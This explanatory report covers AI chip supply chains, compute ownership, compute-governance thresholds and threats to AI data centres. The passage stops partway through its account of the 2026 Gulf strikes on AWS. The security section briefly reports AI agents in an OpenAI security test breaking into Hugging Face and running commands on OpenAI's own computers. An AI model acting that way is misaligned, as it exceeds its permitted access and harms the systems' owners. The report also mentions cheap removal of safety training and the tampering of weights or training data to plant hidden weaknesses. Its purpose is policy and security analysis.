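# Regulating AI computing infrastructure: data-centre security, cloud-designed chips and control of supply

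## What hardware does AI run on, and who supplies it?

Modern AI systems run on specialised computer chips. A handful of companies design these chips, a single company in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the advanced ones, and a few very large technology firms buy most of them. The chips are housed in data centres, buildings that supply them with electricity, cooling and network connections. In this field, *compute* means both the processing power needed to train or run an AI model and the hardware that supplies it. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research non-profit Epoch AI, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and several governments impose duties on developers whose models take more than a set amount of compute to train. Such rules apply to particular companies at specific points in the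 supply chain.

### Models, weights and chips

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers, which engineers call its *weights*. In training, computers run text, images or other data through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired one, and adjust the weights slightly, repeating the process many times. Training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 940 septillion calculations (a septillion is a 1 followed by 24 zeros), according to Our World in Data, which draws on Epoch AI's database of models. Once training ends, the developer can copy the weights like any other file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

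Running a trained model, to answer a question or write a program, is called *inference*. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, but a popular service produces a great many answers. Epoch AI found in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI, with around a billion users, used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference and the other half for research and training.

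Both tasks consist largely of multiplying and adding big tables of numbers, and most of the multiplications do not depend on one another. An AI chip, or accelerator, performs thousands of these simple operations at the same time, whereas an ordinary processor is designed to run a few streams of varied instructions quickly. The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), which descend from chips for drawing video-game images and are sold to all kinds of customers. A *custom AI chip* is one that a cloud or internet company designs, or has a partner design, at first for its own data centres. Google's TPU (tensor processing unit) is the oldest large custom-chip programme. Amazon has Trainium, Microsoft has Maia and Meta has MTIA.

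### From design to data centre

Making a GPU from Nvidia's Blackwell generation involves most of the major companies in the AI chip supply chain. Nvidia's engineers first design the chip's circuits and their physical layout, which takes a year or longer for a leading AI chip, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Nvidia then sends the design files to a *foundry*, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs.

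Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the foundry for nearly every leading AI chip. It builds the circuits on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon about 30 centimetres across, and cuts the wafers into *logic dies*, the pieces that do the arithmetic. A Blackwell GPU joins two of these dies. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest patterns, and only ASML, a company in the Netherlands, makes them.

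A logic die can calculate only as fast as data reach it, so it needs *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the die in the same package. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it. They ship it to TSMC, which mounts memory and logic together using a method called CoWoS, the industry's main form of *advanced packaging*.

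Memory and packaging have limited the supply of AI chips more than logic-die production has. Epoch AI's Venkat Somala estimates that the four largest designers used about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging technology, in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. HBM has also become the most expensive component, at 63% of an AI chip's component costs. Chip designers therefore have to secure packaging capacity at TSMC as well as design a good chip. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports that Nvidia, the market leader, had secured roughly 60% of CoWoS allocation, with about 15% for the chip designer Broadcom and 11% for AMD, Nvidia's nearest rival in GPUs.

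The finished GPU goes into a server. Nvidia sells some complete servers, but firms such as Dell and Supermicro appear to assemble or sell most of them. Because of these intermediaries, Nvidia's direct customer is often not the company that will use the chip. Blackwell GPUs usually come in a cabinet-sized rack of 72, wired to work as one machine. Epoch AI cites an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis that such a rack costs $3.2 million to $3.5 million.

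The rack is then installed in a data centre. An AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. The whole building draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networks and cooling also need electricity. Somala and colleagues put the total capacity of AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State.

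Custom chips have a slightly different supply chain. Google designs the TPU's overall architecture, and Broadcom turns it into a physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. Marvell has played a similar role for Amazon and Microsoft, and Tom's Hardware puts Broadcom and Marvell's combined share of this co-design business at about 95%. Companies develop custom chips partly because Nvidia's are expensive. Epoch AI estimates that a Blackwell B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, while Nvidia's chief executive announced a price of $30,000 to $40,000. Companies with custom chips still depend on TSMC and the three memory makers. Only Huawei, whose access to TSMC was restricted by US export controls, has a largely separate supply chain, which is inside China. Somala expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

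### How much each designer supplies

Counting chips is a poor way to measure supply, because one new chip may do the work of several old ones. Epoch AI converts everything into *H100-equivalents*, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. It takes the peak number of 8-bit operations per second that a chip can perform, divides it by the H100's figure, and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. (US export rules use a related measure, total processing performance.)

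By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and over 66% of the computing capacity. Shipments in the last quarter of 2025 alone had much the same shape, in the figures from Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*:

| Designer | Main AI chips | Shipped, Q4 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Share of the five |
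|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Hopper and Blackwell GPUs | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | TPU | 976,000 | about 22% |
| AMD | Instinct GPUs | 226,000 | about 5% |
| Amazon | Trainium | 221,000 | about 5% |
| Huawei | Ascend | 132,000 | about 3% |

Chip companies rarely publish their sales, so these figures are estimates based on revenue, reported prices and analysts' research. In most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper bound is about twice the lower. The Nvidia estimates are the most reliable. Nvidia has disclosed that it shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100 and its successor, the H200) and 3 million Blackwells outside China up to October 2025; Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Amazon estimates are the least reliable. In March 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate of Trainium2 volumes from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million after taking Amazon's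 disclosures into account. Errors of that size might change the order of AMD and Amazon, but Nvidia would still lead.

The unit is also rough. It is based on specifications on paper, and inference also depends on the speed of memory and of the links between chips. Epoch AI built an index that includes these speeds, and its *AI chips* overview reports that, by this measure, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for plain 8-bit compute.

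Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips. Because the newer chips are more powerful, the computing capacity shipped doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents. That is also about twice what Google's chips contributed in the last quarter of 2025. Google is not necessarily gaining on Nvidia, however. Epoch AI finds that the capacity the whole industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and at that pace total sales would also have doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026.

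### Owning, leasing and renting

The largest buyers are the *hyperscalers*, the biggest cloud and internet companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and, on many lists, Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that these five owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, and three quarters of that was its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. The other four rely mainly on Nvidia, which gets about half of its data-centre revenue from the five. Smaller owners include the *neoclouds*, newer companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius whose main business is renting out AI chips.

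Ownership figures are less certain than sales figures. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a paper on enforcing international AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use Epoch AI's data to estimate who owns the world's stock of AI chips. Their numbers put about 78% with named companies and roughly 6% with Chinese customers as a group, leaving about a sixth with a mixture of small and unknown owners. The ownership data exclude chips smuggled into China, which Epoch AI separately estimates at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. They also don't show where chips are, since companies often build abroad. Customs records suggest that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

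A company can own, lease or rent the compute it uses. If it *owns* chips, it decides what runs on them, though it may share ownership with investors or pledge the chips as security for a loan. If it *leases*, it takes someone else's building or machines for a fixed term, usually of years; Oracle, for example, fills leased data centres with computing equipment that it buys. If it *rents* from a cloud company, it pays to use chips that the cloud company houses and maintains, and reaches them over a network. Renting of this kind is called *remote access*, and it ranges from very small purchases to contracts so large that they are hard to distinguish from leases. Anyone with a Google Cloud account could rent a sixth-generation TPU in May 2026 for $2.70 an hour, whereas OpenAI has a reported $300 billion, five-year contract with Oracle that starts in 2027, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s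 TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*.

The chains of rental can have several links. Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and lets them on to its own customers. Meta, one of the largest owners of all, also rents from Google and CoreWeave. Nvidia even rents back chips that it has sold, to run a cloud service of its own. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* dataset, rented chips count as the cloud company's, so a separate dataset estimates what the leading AI developers use:

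| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents, with 90% interval) | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | Mostly its parent company's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | Mostly its parent company's |
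| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million) | Mostly its own |

The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially wide because neither Google nor Meta discloses how it divides its chips between its AI laboratory, its other products and, in Google's case, its cloud customers.

### One developer and its suppliers

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows how entangled these roles can become. It is a very large customer of both Amazon and Google. By October 2025 Amazon had about 500,000 Trainium2 chips running for Anthropic at a site in Indiana. That month Anthropic also committed to using up to a million of Google's TPUs, in what Tom's Hardware calls the largest deal in Google Cloud's history. Anthropic has since become a customer of SpaceX as well. Epoch AI lists it as the user of Colossus 1, a data centre that SpaceXAI owns.

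Anthropic also competes with the companies that rent it computing power. Google DeepMind's Gemini models and SpaceXAI's Grok are direct rivals to Claude, and Amazon has a less advanced model-building division. At the same time, the big cloud companies resell Claude to their own customers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic counts all of those sales as its own revenue, then pays the cloud company for the computing and also gives it a share of the revenue.

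Amazon and Google both hold stakes in Anthropic. When Anthropic grows, Google collects more rent, a larger share of revenue and a gain on its stake, but it may also lose Gemini customers to Claude. Google also decides how many of its scarce TPUs go to its own laboratory and how many it rents to Anthropic. Anthropic's chip suppliers have begun to arrange its borrowing as well. In June 2026, Broadcom, working with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, closed a first $35 billion of financing for one gigawatt of computing capacity for Anthropic, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

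## Why regulate computing hardware at all?

AI developers depend on a few companies for their chips, so a government can influence AI by regulating those companies. Researchers call this *compute governance*. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard argument for it. The paper's nineteen authors, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, disagree about which policies would be wise.

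Their argument starts from the importance of compute to the most capable models. As developers put more compute into training, a model's average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve, a pattern known as a *scaling law*. Scaling laws are much worse at predicting when a model will acquire a particular skill. Developers have acted on this pattern, and the training compute of notable AI models doubled about every six months, growing 350-million-fold in 13 years. In the model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of an AI system's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete. The model assumes that AI systems cannot speed up their own development through better software alone, an assumption the paper itself calls contestable.

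Governments regulate most products when companies sell them or people use them. Sastry and colleagues expect regulation at that stage to be inadequate for the most dangerous AI models, because a copy of a model could be stolen and needs little hardware to run. Barnett (2026) says in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. A training run is therefore much easier to find than a copy of the finished model.

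### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues rate compute, the other ingredients of AI and the finished model on four properties that make something easier to govern:

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
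| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Compute is *detectable* because large clusters of chips need large buildings and a lot of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon announced in 2023 draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Outsiders can still study such sites in 2026, even in China. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

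Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can detect most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, mainly from satellite images of their cooling equipment. Smaller sites are harder to find, because one a tenth of that size has much the same cooling equipment as a hospital or a hotel. The 10,000 figure rests on a single open analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better, but an owner who hides a site makes it harder to find at any size. Even after finding a site, outsiders still need another way to learn what its chips are doing.

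Compute is *excludable* because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. By contrast, anyone can copy an algorithm once it is public. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, and failed. Exclusion is imperfect for chips too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 GPUs in eight months before the US Department of Justice broke it up. But even Epoch AI's upper estimate for all chip smuggling into China is about half of what Nvidia shipped in the last quarter of 2025.

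Compute is *quantifiable* because people can count chips and look up their speed. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If 10,000 of them run at 30% of that rate, a realistic figure for training, they complete 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) in about 39 days. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on figures that companies report themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

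The *supply* of chips has become somewhat less concentrated at the design stage. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPUs at over 90%. With custom chips included, Nvidia now supplies about two thirds of new computing capacity. Manufacturing has changed less, and Koopmanschap and Barten think it is unlikely to disperse in the coming years. Ansari is less confident and describes a narrowing window. The main reason for caution is Huawei's separate supply chain. Sastry and colleagues had warned that denying China chips would encourage it to build one.

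### Seeing, directing and enforcing

According to Sastry and colleagues, these properties give governments three capacities. They call the first *visibility*, which means knowing who is building what. Their main example is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. It required companies to tell the US government the location and computing power of their largest clusters, and to give notice of very large training runs. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari thinks the order showed that such reporting is workable, although nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a company had reason to mislead. Much of the public information on who owns AI chips now comes from Epoch AI, which cannot compel anyone to answer its questions.

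*Allocation* means directing compute towards some projects or countries and away from others. For instance, a government can subsidise chips for universities, or several governments can share a cluster. Sastry and colleagues discuss a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle-physics laboratory. The project might concentrate on safety research or public goods such as clean energy, but they also warn that it could be one of the most radical expansions of international organisations' power in history.

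The best-known use of allocation so far is the US export controls on China, which aim to deny chips to a rival. The results are mixed. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that it said rivalled the leading American ones, and Gomes takes this as proof that export controls alone cannot prevent the development of capable models. Yet the Horinger estimate suggests that China's compute is still far behind. Both can be true, because a country can be short of chips overall and still have enough to train a few good models.

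*Enforcement* means making people obey the rules. For example, a cloud company could refuse a large order until the customer submits the results of a safety audit, and later cut off a customer that breaks the conditions. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues also described chips that cannot link up into large clusters, and training runs that start only when several parties approve them cryptographically, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. They called these ideas highly speculative. In 2026, Ansari still finds that the chip-based mechanisms most useful for verifying a treaty are the least mature. For now, enforcement mostly consists of fines, refused licences and prosecutions.

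### Compute thresholds in law

Several laws use the amount of compute used in training to decide which AI models need extra scrutiny. They measure it in *floating-point operations* (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that chips perform. Epoch AI considers training compute a useful proxy for a model's capabilities, because models trained with more of it tend to do better on benchmarks. Developers can also calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet.

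| Rule | Threshold (operations) | What follows above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on general-purpose AI | 10^23, if the model can generate language, or images or video from text | Probably a general-purpose model, with transparency and copyright duties | Non-binding, July 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of "systemic risk": duties to evaluate the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents | In force |
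| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reporting, with penalties of up to $1 million | Enacted 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report to the government | Revoked January 2025 |

The EU's rule is more flexible than a fixed compute threshold. As *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains, the legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have them, though its developer can try to rebut this. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using a list of criteria, only one of which concerns compute. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) urges the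 Commission to consider designating ESM3, a biology model trained with 10^24 operations.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is becoming outdated. It singled out the very largest models when the EU chose it, but Epoch AI has since identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above that level, and GPT-6 Astra used about 94 times as much. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens more models would pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had asked it to. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, without a full vote of the European Parliament.

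Raising the threshold could instead exclude advanced models. Some experts recommend 10^26 operations, the figure in California's law. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, took only 6.6×10^25 operations to train, so that threshold would have excluded it. Any fixed number will tend to include outdated models or exclude efficient new ones, so regulators will have to keep revising it.

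Thresholds also miss some risks wherever they are set. A specialised model can be powerful with little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than human experts, took less than 10^23 operations to train. This is why the US order had a much lower threshold for biological models. Small changes after training can also matter. Researchers used $200 and one GPU to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, whose weights Meta had published. EU guidelines impose duties only on those who modify a model significantly, and Gomes points out that a change like this would be too small to count.

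Finally, every rule in the table counts only training. Ansari (2026) concludes in *Beyond Training* that thresholds are useful for identifying models that deserve a closer look but cannot govern what happens once a model is in use. Most researchers Ansari reviews, including those who defend thresholds, take a similar view.

### Will dangerous AI keep needing so much hardware?

The case for regulating compute weakens if people can build dangerous AI with few chips. Each year, developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability because they find better algorithms and training data. Estimates of how fast this requirement falls vary widely. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* puts it at about 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic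 Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 60-fold with one weighting of the data and 16-fold with another. MIRI is a research institute whose staff have proposed an international ban on large training runs. At tenfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched in two years with 10^24, well below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

Sastry and colleagues reply that efficiency also helps the companies with the most chips. Last year's capabilities become cheap, but the best models still need an enormous cluster. Some improvements favour large developers. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a small training budget and 26 times as efficient at a budget 30 times larger.

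This reply works better for some dangers than for others. If a government worries about which country or company has the most powerful AI, relative capability matters, and large clusters should remain decisive for as long as more compute produces better models. If it worries that a model of some fixed capability could help a novice make a pathogen, rules on hardware can only buy time, because falling compute needs will eventually let small groups train such a model, however far ahead the leaders are by then. Sastry and colleagues suggest using the large clusters that governments can regulate to build defences against threats from clusters too small to regulate. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, thinks that compute governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

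Developers can also improve results after training by letting a model reason for longer or attempt a problem many times. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that works through a problem repeatedly. This possibility is a strong objection to training thresholds but a weaker one to regulating hardware, since the same chips can both train and run models. Barnett notes that if a dangerous task needs a great deal of computation at the time of use, it may be feasible only on large clusters, which regulators would already be monitoring.

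Dangerous uses are much harder to pick out among huge numbers of small requests. Ansari's *Beyond Training* assesses twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or controlling models in use. Fifteen rely on technology that a major provider already runs commercially. None is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

Training may also spread across many sites. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish companies that divide a training run among several clusters from communities whose members contribute their own machines. They warn that both could make training harder to detect and shut down. Rahman finds that developers could evade current thresholds this way, at a higher cost, and recommends countermeasures such as chip tracking and whistleblowing. Developers would still need to obtain the chips, and Kryś and colleagues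 expect export controls to remain relevant.

Rules about data centres also cannot recall *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosted more than two million public ones by 2025, and people can run compressed versions of many on ordinary computers. Gomes argues that restricting open weights would push users towards smuggled chips, unsupervised tools and foreign providers. It would also hurt countries that cannot train their own models. A 2024 study found that only 30 countries had public cloud regions with GPUs.

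Gomes nevertheless favours governing hardware, through safeguards in the chips that run the models, and objects mainly to restricting the weights. Barnett would prevent catastrophically dangerous models from being trained, because nobody could verify that every copy of a finished model had been deleted. Large open-weight models still need large training runs. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8×10^25 operations to train, so a law like the EU's can impose duties on the developer of such a model before anyone downloads it. The smaller models that others derive from it are much harder to regulate.

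### Surveillance and concentrated power

Records of what people compute can reveal private information and trade secrets, and a regulator that collects them becomes a target for spies. Sastry and colleagues therefore want governments to leave consumer hardware and small clusters alone. They calculated that renting the compute for a training run of 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million at the prices of the time. No individual or university laboratory would spend nearly that much, so a duty to report runs of that size invades hardly anyone's privacy.

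That protection is difficult to maintain if a dangerous model takes fewer chips each year, because a regulator who wants to catch every attempt has to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. One proposed treaty, discussed by Rahman and by Koopmanschap and Barten, would monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, and a university department might own one that size. Privacy is an even stronger objection to monitoring how people use models, because their questions to a chatbot reveal more about them than a company's training run does.

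Control over compute is also a form of political power. Sastry and colleagues worry that a government could use it to suppress dissent, or that large companies could influence the regulator to keep rivals out. Even a well-meaning regulator with a veto over large training runs might block valuable projects. Some engineers would rather remove the bottleneck than regulate it. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) presents a way to split up training so that networks of smaller participants could build capable models on consumer hardware. Despite their warnings, Kryś and colleagues also say decentralised AI could help check harmful concentrations of power.

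Five hyperscalers already own most compute, so leaving it unregulated would not spread it out. Governments could reduce this concentration, for example by paying for public clusters, but rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow could increase it. Sastry and colleagues recommend legal safeguards and regular reviews of what the rules cover. Regulation and competition policy still have conflicting aims, because a few large suppliers are easier to regulate than many small ones, while competition authorities generally want more suppliers.

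### From the general case to particular measures

The general argument shows that governments can regulate compute more easily than data, algorithms or finished models. It does not show that any particular measure is worth adopting, and Sastry and colleagues do not endorse one. Different measures rely on different properties of compute. Export controls depend mainly on excludability and concentrated supply, and can have some effect even if nobody knows what the chips are used for. Training thresholds depend on measurement and, at present, on honest reporting. A ban on large training runs depends on finding hidden clusters, which Koopmanschap and Barten expect to become intractable sooner than tracking new chips or monitoring known sites.

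Barnett argues that the monitoring needed to halt AI development is largely the same as that needed to slow it or steer it towards safer methods. A government could set up this monitoring before deciding how strictly to use it. It would be less useful to a government that relied mainly on legal liability or companies' reports about their own safety practices.

Even those who favour an international limit disagree about how strict it should be. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes an initial ceiling of 10^25 operations per training run, while other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare range from 10^24 to 10^27. The lowest limit would have prohibited GPT-4, released in 2023 and trained with an estimated 2.1×10^25 operations, and the highest would still allow GPT-6 Astra.

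## What makes AI data centres targets?

AI data centres attract attackers for some of the same reasons that they suit regulators. They are large, hard to hide, and hold many valuable things in one place. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's guide for developers, cites the sensitive data they hold from many industries, the chips that US export controls are supposed to keep from adversaries, and the widespread disruption that an attack could cause. Attackers also have reason to steal model weights. Only some of the attacks that security analysts warn about have a public precedent. In 2026 Iranian drones and missiles did more damage to Amazon's data centres than any publicly reported hack.

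### What an attacker could want

A thief who copies a model's weights gets a trained model without paying for the training. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. Lee (2025) warns in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* that stolen models would let others build similar ones more cheaply. A thief could also remove a model's safety training, as researchers did cheaply with Llama 2 Chat. An outsider would usually need the access rights of someone who works with the weights, and might get them by deceiving or recruiting that person or by exploiting a flaw in software they use.

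Knowledge of how a company trains its models can be valuable too, because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Code, documents and conversations contain this knowledge, so a spy may not need to go near a data centre. Customer data is a more traditional target. In Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026), Scott Algeier, who runs a group where technology companies share information about threats, compares the attackers to bank robbers because they go where the data is. Criminals often get in by tricking employees or customer-support staff, and may then encrypt the data and demand a ransom. Lee also describes *side-channel attacks*, in which a spy infers what a processor is doing from its sound, its electromagnetic field or the power its fans use.

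An intruder who can change files could tamper with a model's weights or training data to make it give biased answers or to plant a hidden weakness. A milder case occurred in May 2025 when, by xAI's account, someone made an unauthorised change to the standing instructions of its chatbot, Grok. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The change did not alter the weights, and xAI did not report an outside break-in.

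Attackers may want a data centre's computing power even when it holds nothing else worth stealing. Someone who hijacks a cloud customer's account can run programs at that customer's expense. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a think-tank report, suggests that attackers who controlled a data centre's workloads could make its electricity demand jump or fall by more than 100 megawatts, which might set off failures across the local grid. The report gives no example of anyone doing this on purpose, although data centres have unexpectedly disconnected from two of the main US grids since September 2025.

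The threat can come from a program that a legitimate user is running in the data centre. In July 2026, AI agents in a security test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. OpenAI says five agents also ran commands on its own research computers.

The chips themselves are worth stealing because they are expensive and some countries cannot buy them legally. But breaking into a data centre is an awkward way to get them, and smugglers have used false shipping papers instead.

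Stopping a service requires less access than any other attack. Attackers can flood a network with traffic from outside, as actors in China did to Google in 2017, according to Lee. They can also cut off a building's power or water, or bomb it. Even short interruptions are expensive. In 2021, a fault in network equipment disrupted part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, for five hours and cost the company $34 million in revenue. Bloomberg Government reports that even a slight disruption can have long-term consequences for training AI models. That is probably true of losing a whole building but too strong for most outages, because developers regularly save a training run's progress and can resume from the last copy.

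### Insiders and suppliers

Many defences are useless against people the company has already let in. An insider can copy files, sabotage machines or plant software for later use. American Security Project cites industry surveys in which insiders cause breaches five times as often as outsiders. These figures depend on what companies notice and choose to admit, and they presumably include a lot of minor misconduct. American Security Project also says that no US federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data centre.

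Attackers can also reach data centres through their suppliers. A few companies make the controllers for data centres' power, cooling and fire-suppression systems, and the makers of the controllers' components are often hard to trace. American technology firms also buy circuit boards, optical links and liquid-cooling parts from China. A supplier, or a spy working inside one, could secretly tamper with this equipment or its software updates. Hackers can also attack the supplier itself. In 2024, according to Lee, hackers used ransomware against Bender, a German company that provides power equipment for data centres, and accessed its account and banking data.

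In 2018 Bloomberg reported the most famous case of alleged hardware tampering, in which Chinese spies were said to have added tiny chips to server boards made by Supermicro. Lee treats the story as fact, but it may not have happened. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the boards. Buying sensitive parts from a rival country creates a vulnerability, but that is not evidence that the rival has exploited it.

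### Cooling, power and water

Servers cannot run for long without cooling, and the computers that manage cooling are usually simpler and less well protected than the servers. Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that someone who compromised these systems could in effect shut down all the computers in the building. WilmerHale compares this risk to an October 2026 attack in which hackers took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature until shops had to throw away stock. A large data centre should have better security than a supermarket, but it uses similar equipment.

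Attackers could also target the utilities that supply a data centre. The largest data centres use up to 5 million gallons of water a day, often from a town's water system with few IT staff. In November 2023, hackers from Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps got into a controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, defaced its screen and forced staff to run the system by hand. American Security Project notes that water systems serving data centres use similar controllers. Neither it nor WilmerHale describes hackers shutting down an AI data centre this way. The closest example in American Security Project's report, based only on the attackers' own claim, is from 2024, when hackers linked to Ukraine's security service said they had virtually destroyed a data centre used by the Russian military and by energy and telecoms companies.

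American officials worry most about *pre-positioning*, in which a state gains lasting access to a network in peacetime so that it can disrupt the network in a war. The best-known example is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China, which denies involvement. In February 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported that the hackers had kept access to some American communications, energy, transport and water networks for at least five years. The FBI identified about 200 organisations that the group had compromised, including thirteen gas-pipeline operators and the port of Houston. The hackers spent ten months inside the network of a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts.

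The intrusions are well documented, but their purpose is an inference. CISA concluded with high confidence that China wanted to be able to disrupt these services in a conflict, which American Security Project takes to mean a conflict over Taiwan. The conclusion is reasonable, because a water utility holds few secrets that would justify five years of spying. The effect on AI is a further inference, since the victims that American Security Project names are utilities, pipelines, telecoms companies and transport bodies. An attack on them might stop a data centre as a side effect. Data centres have backup generators, but a long loss of water or grid power would be much harder to withstand than a brief one.

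### The Gulf strikes of 2026

The clearest case of a deliberate attack on data centres took place in the Persian Gulf, days after the United States began air strikes on Iran. AWS had a *region*, or cluster of data centres, in the United Arab Emirates and another in Bahrain. Each region has at least three *availability zones*, which are separate sites within 100 kilometres of one another. If one zone fails, the others are supposed to take over.

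At about 4:30 pm UAE time on 1 March, something hit a data centre in one of AWS's UAE zones and started a fire. Firefighters cut the power, including the backup generators, while they put out the fire. AWS (2026) first described the problem on its public status page as a "localized power issue" and some hours later wrote that "objects" had struck the building.

For most of a day, the design worked roughly as AWS intended. AWS's main storage service, S3, ran normally, and customers who had spread their software across several zones could keep running it. Others crowded into the two remaining zones, where new machines took longer to start. At about 10 a.m. on 2 March, a second UAE zone lost power, minutes after a zone in Bahrain had failed.

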